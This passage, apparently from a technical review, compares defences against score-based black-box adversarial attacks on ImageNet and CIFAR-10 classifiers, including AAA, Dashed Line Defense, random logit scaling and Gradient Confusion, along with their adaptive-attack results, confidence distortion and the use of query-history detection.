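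Reviewers of the AAA paper pointed out that attackers could adapt to this version. Its developers then proposed AAA-sine, which follows a wavy curve, and presented it as resistant to such attackers. In 2026 two groups showed that it wasn't. In *Random Logit Scaling*, adapting the attack raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 81%, although successful attacks then took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115. Fu and colleagues found a similar weakness on ImageNet.

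Fu and colleagues' own proposal, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), makes the returned margin jump between two lines. Write b for the start of the interval that contains L, which is L/τ rounded down and multiplied by τ. The lines are

upper: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

lower: b + hτ − h(L − b)

A smaller true margin gives a smaller returned margin on the upper line and a larger one on the lower line. DLD divides each interval into narrow strips and alternates between the two lines. In the main experiments, τ was 6, h was 0.3 and each strip was 0.12 wide. The next table shows what an attacker would see near a true margin of 3.

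| True margin | Line | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | upper | 3.90 |
| 2.8 | lower | 0.96 |
| 2.7 | upper | 3.69 |
| 2.6 | lower | 1.02 |

An attacker who lowers the margin from 3.0 to 2.8 sees a large improvement and keeps the change. Lowering it further, to 2.7 or 2.6, then appears to make the attack worse. Every smaller positive margin gives a returned value above 0.96, so an ordinary search stays at 2.8 unless a single change happens to produce a wrong label.

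Fu and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, one per class, using Square Attack with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 2,500 queries. They ran the ordinary attack and three variants designed for an attacker who suspects a defence. The table shows the accuracy after the ordinary attack, then the lowest accuracy after any of the four attacks.

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
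|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% / 1.6% | 3.1% / 3.1% | 15.1% / 15.1% |
| RND, noise 0.02 | 53.3% / 53.1% | 53.8% / 53.8% | 73.0% / 73.0% |
| AAA-linear | 73.4% / 22.2% | 79.9% / 17.5% | 91.9% / 40.6% |
| AAA-sine | 52.4% / 36.8% | 61.7% / 41.5% | 70.5% / 56.3% |
| DLD | 72.3% / 60.9% | 76.4% / 66.3% | 91.0% / 81.4% |

AAA-linear was slightly better than DLD against the ordinary attack but far worse against an adapted one. DLD had the best worst case on all three networks. Fu and colleagues considered only four variants of one attack, and another variant might do better. Their description of the result as a global Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy, is therefore too strong. None of the variants was designed specifically for random noise, so RND's worst case is probably lower than the one in the table.

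The variant that did best against DLD on the WideResNet reduced accuracy to 60.9%, compared with 58.1% on the undefended network. It evidently made little use of the scores, so DLD had little to disrupt. As with random scaling, many images seem to be vulnerable whatever the service does to its scores.

The paper also proves a bound for a version of DLD that picks the upper line at random with probability p. Suppose no single step can change the true margin by more than ε. The ordinary attack then succeeds, even with unlimited queries, with a probability of at most

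p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

For τ = 6, p = 0.5 and ε = 1, the theorem gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%, but in the experiment the ordinary attack succeeded on 27.7% of the images for the WideResNet. The figures are consistent because the theorem assumes that every image starts with a margin of at least τ and that the attack moves in small steps. Many images, including those that most need protection, start closer to the boundary, and Square Attack's early squares can change the margin a great deal.

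DLD never changes the label, so it does not reduce accuracy, but it can severely distort confidence. For example, a true margin of 5.9 falls on the lower line, where the returned margin is only 0.03. If only two classes mattered, the service would report 51% confidence in a label to which the network had given 99.7%. A smaller τ would distort the scores less, but Fu and colleagues found that it also weakened the defence, especially when the attacker could make larger changes.

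### Gradient Confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* comes from the same laboratory as Random Logit Scaling and, like AAA, uses no randomness. Its defence computes how the network's logits respond to changes in the pixels, then searches for altered scores that would lead an attacker to infer a gradient pointing away from the true one. To keep the answer useful to customers, the top label must stay the same and the scores should change by no more than 0.5 in total, counting increases and decreases together. To save time on ImageNet, the method adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores, then rescales all 1,000 to add up to 1.

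The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 1,000 queries, a tenth of the budget in the Random Logit Scaling tests. On a ResNet-50, the defence cut the success rate of Bandits under the L∞ limit from 87.1% to 35.7%, while AAA cut it to 37.9% and random scaling to 47.8%. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%. AAA did better there, cutting the rate to 26.7%. It also did better against SignHunter, which succeeded 15.1% of the time against AAA and 21.4% against the paper's defence. The results therefore support the paper's claim of state-of-the-art robustness better for the ResNet-50 than for the transformer.

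The ranking of the defences changed when the attacker adapted. The paper tried two adapted versions of Square Attack on the transformer and took the more successful one for each defence. The success rates were 30.1% for Gradient Confusion, 36.2% for random scaling and 40.5% for AAA. But an attacker can also use the ordinary attack, which had succeeded on 33.8% of the images in the main test of Gradient Confusion. That figure is a fairer worst case for Gradient Confusion, and it is still the lowest of the three.

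The paper's explanation for these results seems incomplete. On ten ImageNet images, the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the altered scores averaged between 24.5° and 84.4°, with many near 50°. A small step at 50° to the gradient still makes 64% as much progress as a step straight along it. For a random search that takes very small steps, the paper's theorem implies that an angle of 50° leads to a wrong decision about 28% of the time. NES and AutoZOOM succeed with much less accurate gradient estimates. Part of the difference may be that their errors mostly cancel over many steps, while a consistent bias does not. The altered scores may also jump from one query to the next in ways the angle doesn't measure.

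Gradient Confusion changed the scores more than any other defence in the paper. The average total change on ImageNet was 0.58, compared with 0.33 for random scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for RND. This means that 29 percentage points of confidence moved from some classes to others. The average also exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, presumably because the method rescales the scores after the optimisation. The paper reports about 15% extra computing time, which looks low because computing a gradient usually takes at least as long as classifying the image. The defender also needs access to the network's weights, whereas random scaling and DLD need only its outputs.

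### When the attacker ignores the scores

All defences that alter only the scores keep the label correct, so they do nothing against an attacker who uses only labels, as the papers on DLD and random scaling both acknowledge. At best, they make the scores useless to an attacker, who can still use the labels.

Withholding scores makes attacks more expensive. In the untargeted ImageNet comparison by Guo and colleagues, the three decision-based attacks needed averages of 30,000, 71,100 and 123,407 queries, compared with 1,665 for SimBA, which uses scores. At Google's 2019 price, the cheapest of the three would have cost $45 per image, compared with $2.50 for SimBA. Decision-based attacks have improved since, so the gap is probably smaller now.

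A service could get the same protection by not returning scores at all. Altering them instead gives customers some indication of confidence, but it does the most harm to the customers who need that information. A hospital, for example, may want a person to check every image classified with low confidence, and other systems use a small gap between the top two scores to recognise images unlike anything in the training data. *Random Logit Scaling* recommends its defence mainly where the top label matters more than accurate confidence, and in many such cases the service could return just the label.

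AAA is an exception because it also optimises the scores for calibration. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the calibration error from 2.7% to 2.2%, so customers would have received slightly better confidence scores than without the defence. But attackers who adapted to AAA have weakened it more clearly than the other defences. Random scaling and DLD held up better in their developers' tests, but they distort confidence more. None of the three 2026 proposals has yet had the independent scrutiny that exposed AAA's weakness.

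Adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes, so it can help against decision-based attacks too. But it requires retraining the network and usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, and Square Attack still succeeded on most images in the tests by Yin and colleagues.

### Detecting repeated queries

A service can also look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives, without changing its answers. Most score-based attacks send hundreds or thousands of versions of one photograph. Under an L∞ limit of 0.05, no two versions differ by more than 0.10 in any pixel value, and ordinary customers rarely send so many near-copies. The service can compare each new image with a record of earlier queries and restrict an account that sends too many similar ones. Fu and colleagues cite three papers on detection from query histories, one from 2020 and two from 2025, and note that such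 methods limit how many queries an attacker can make. The service has to store and search its records, and it risks flagging innocent customers who upload bursts of photographs or frames from a video. Detection works best against attacks that need many queries, so it complements defences that force an attacker to send more of them. It is much less useful against surrogate-based attacks such as BASES, which need only a few queries per image.
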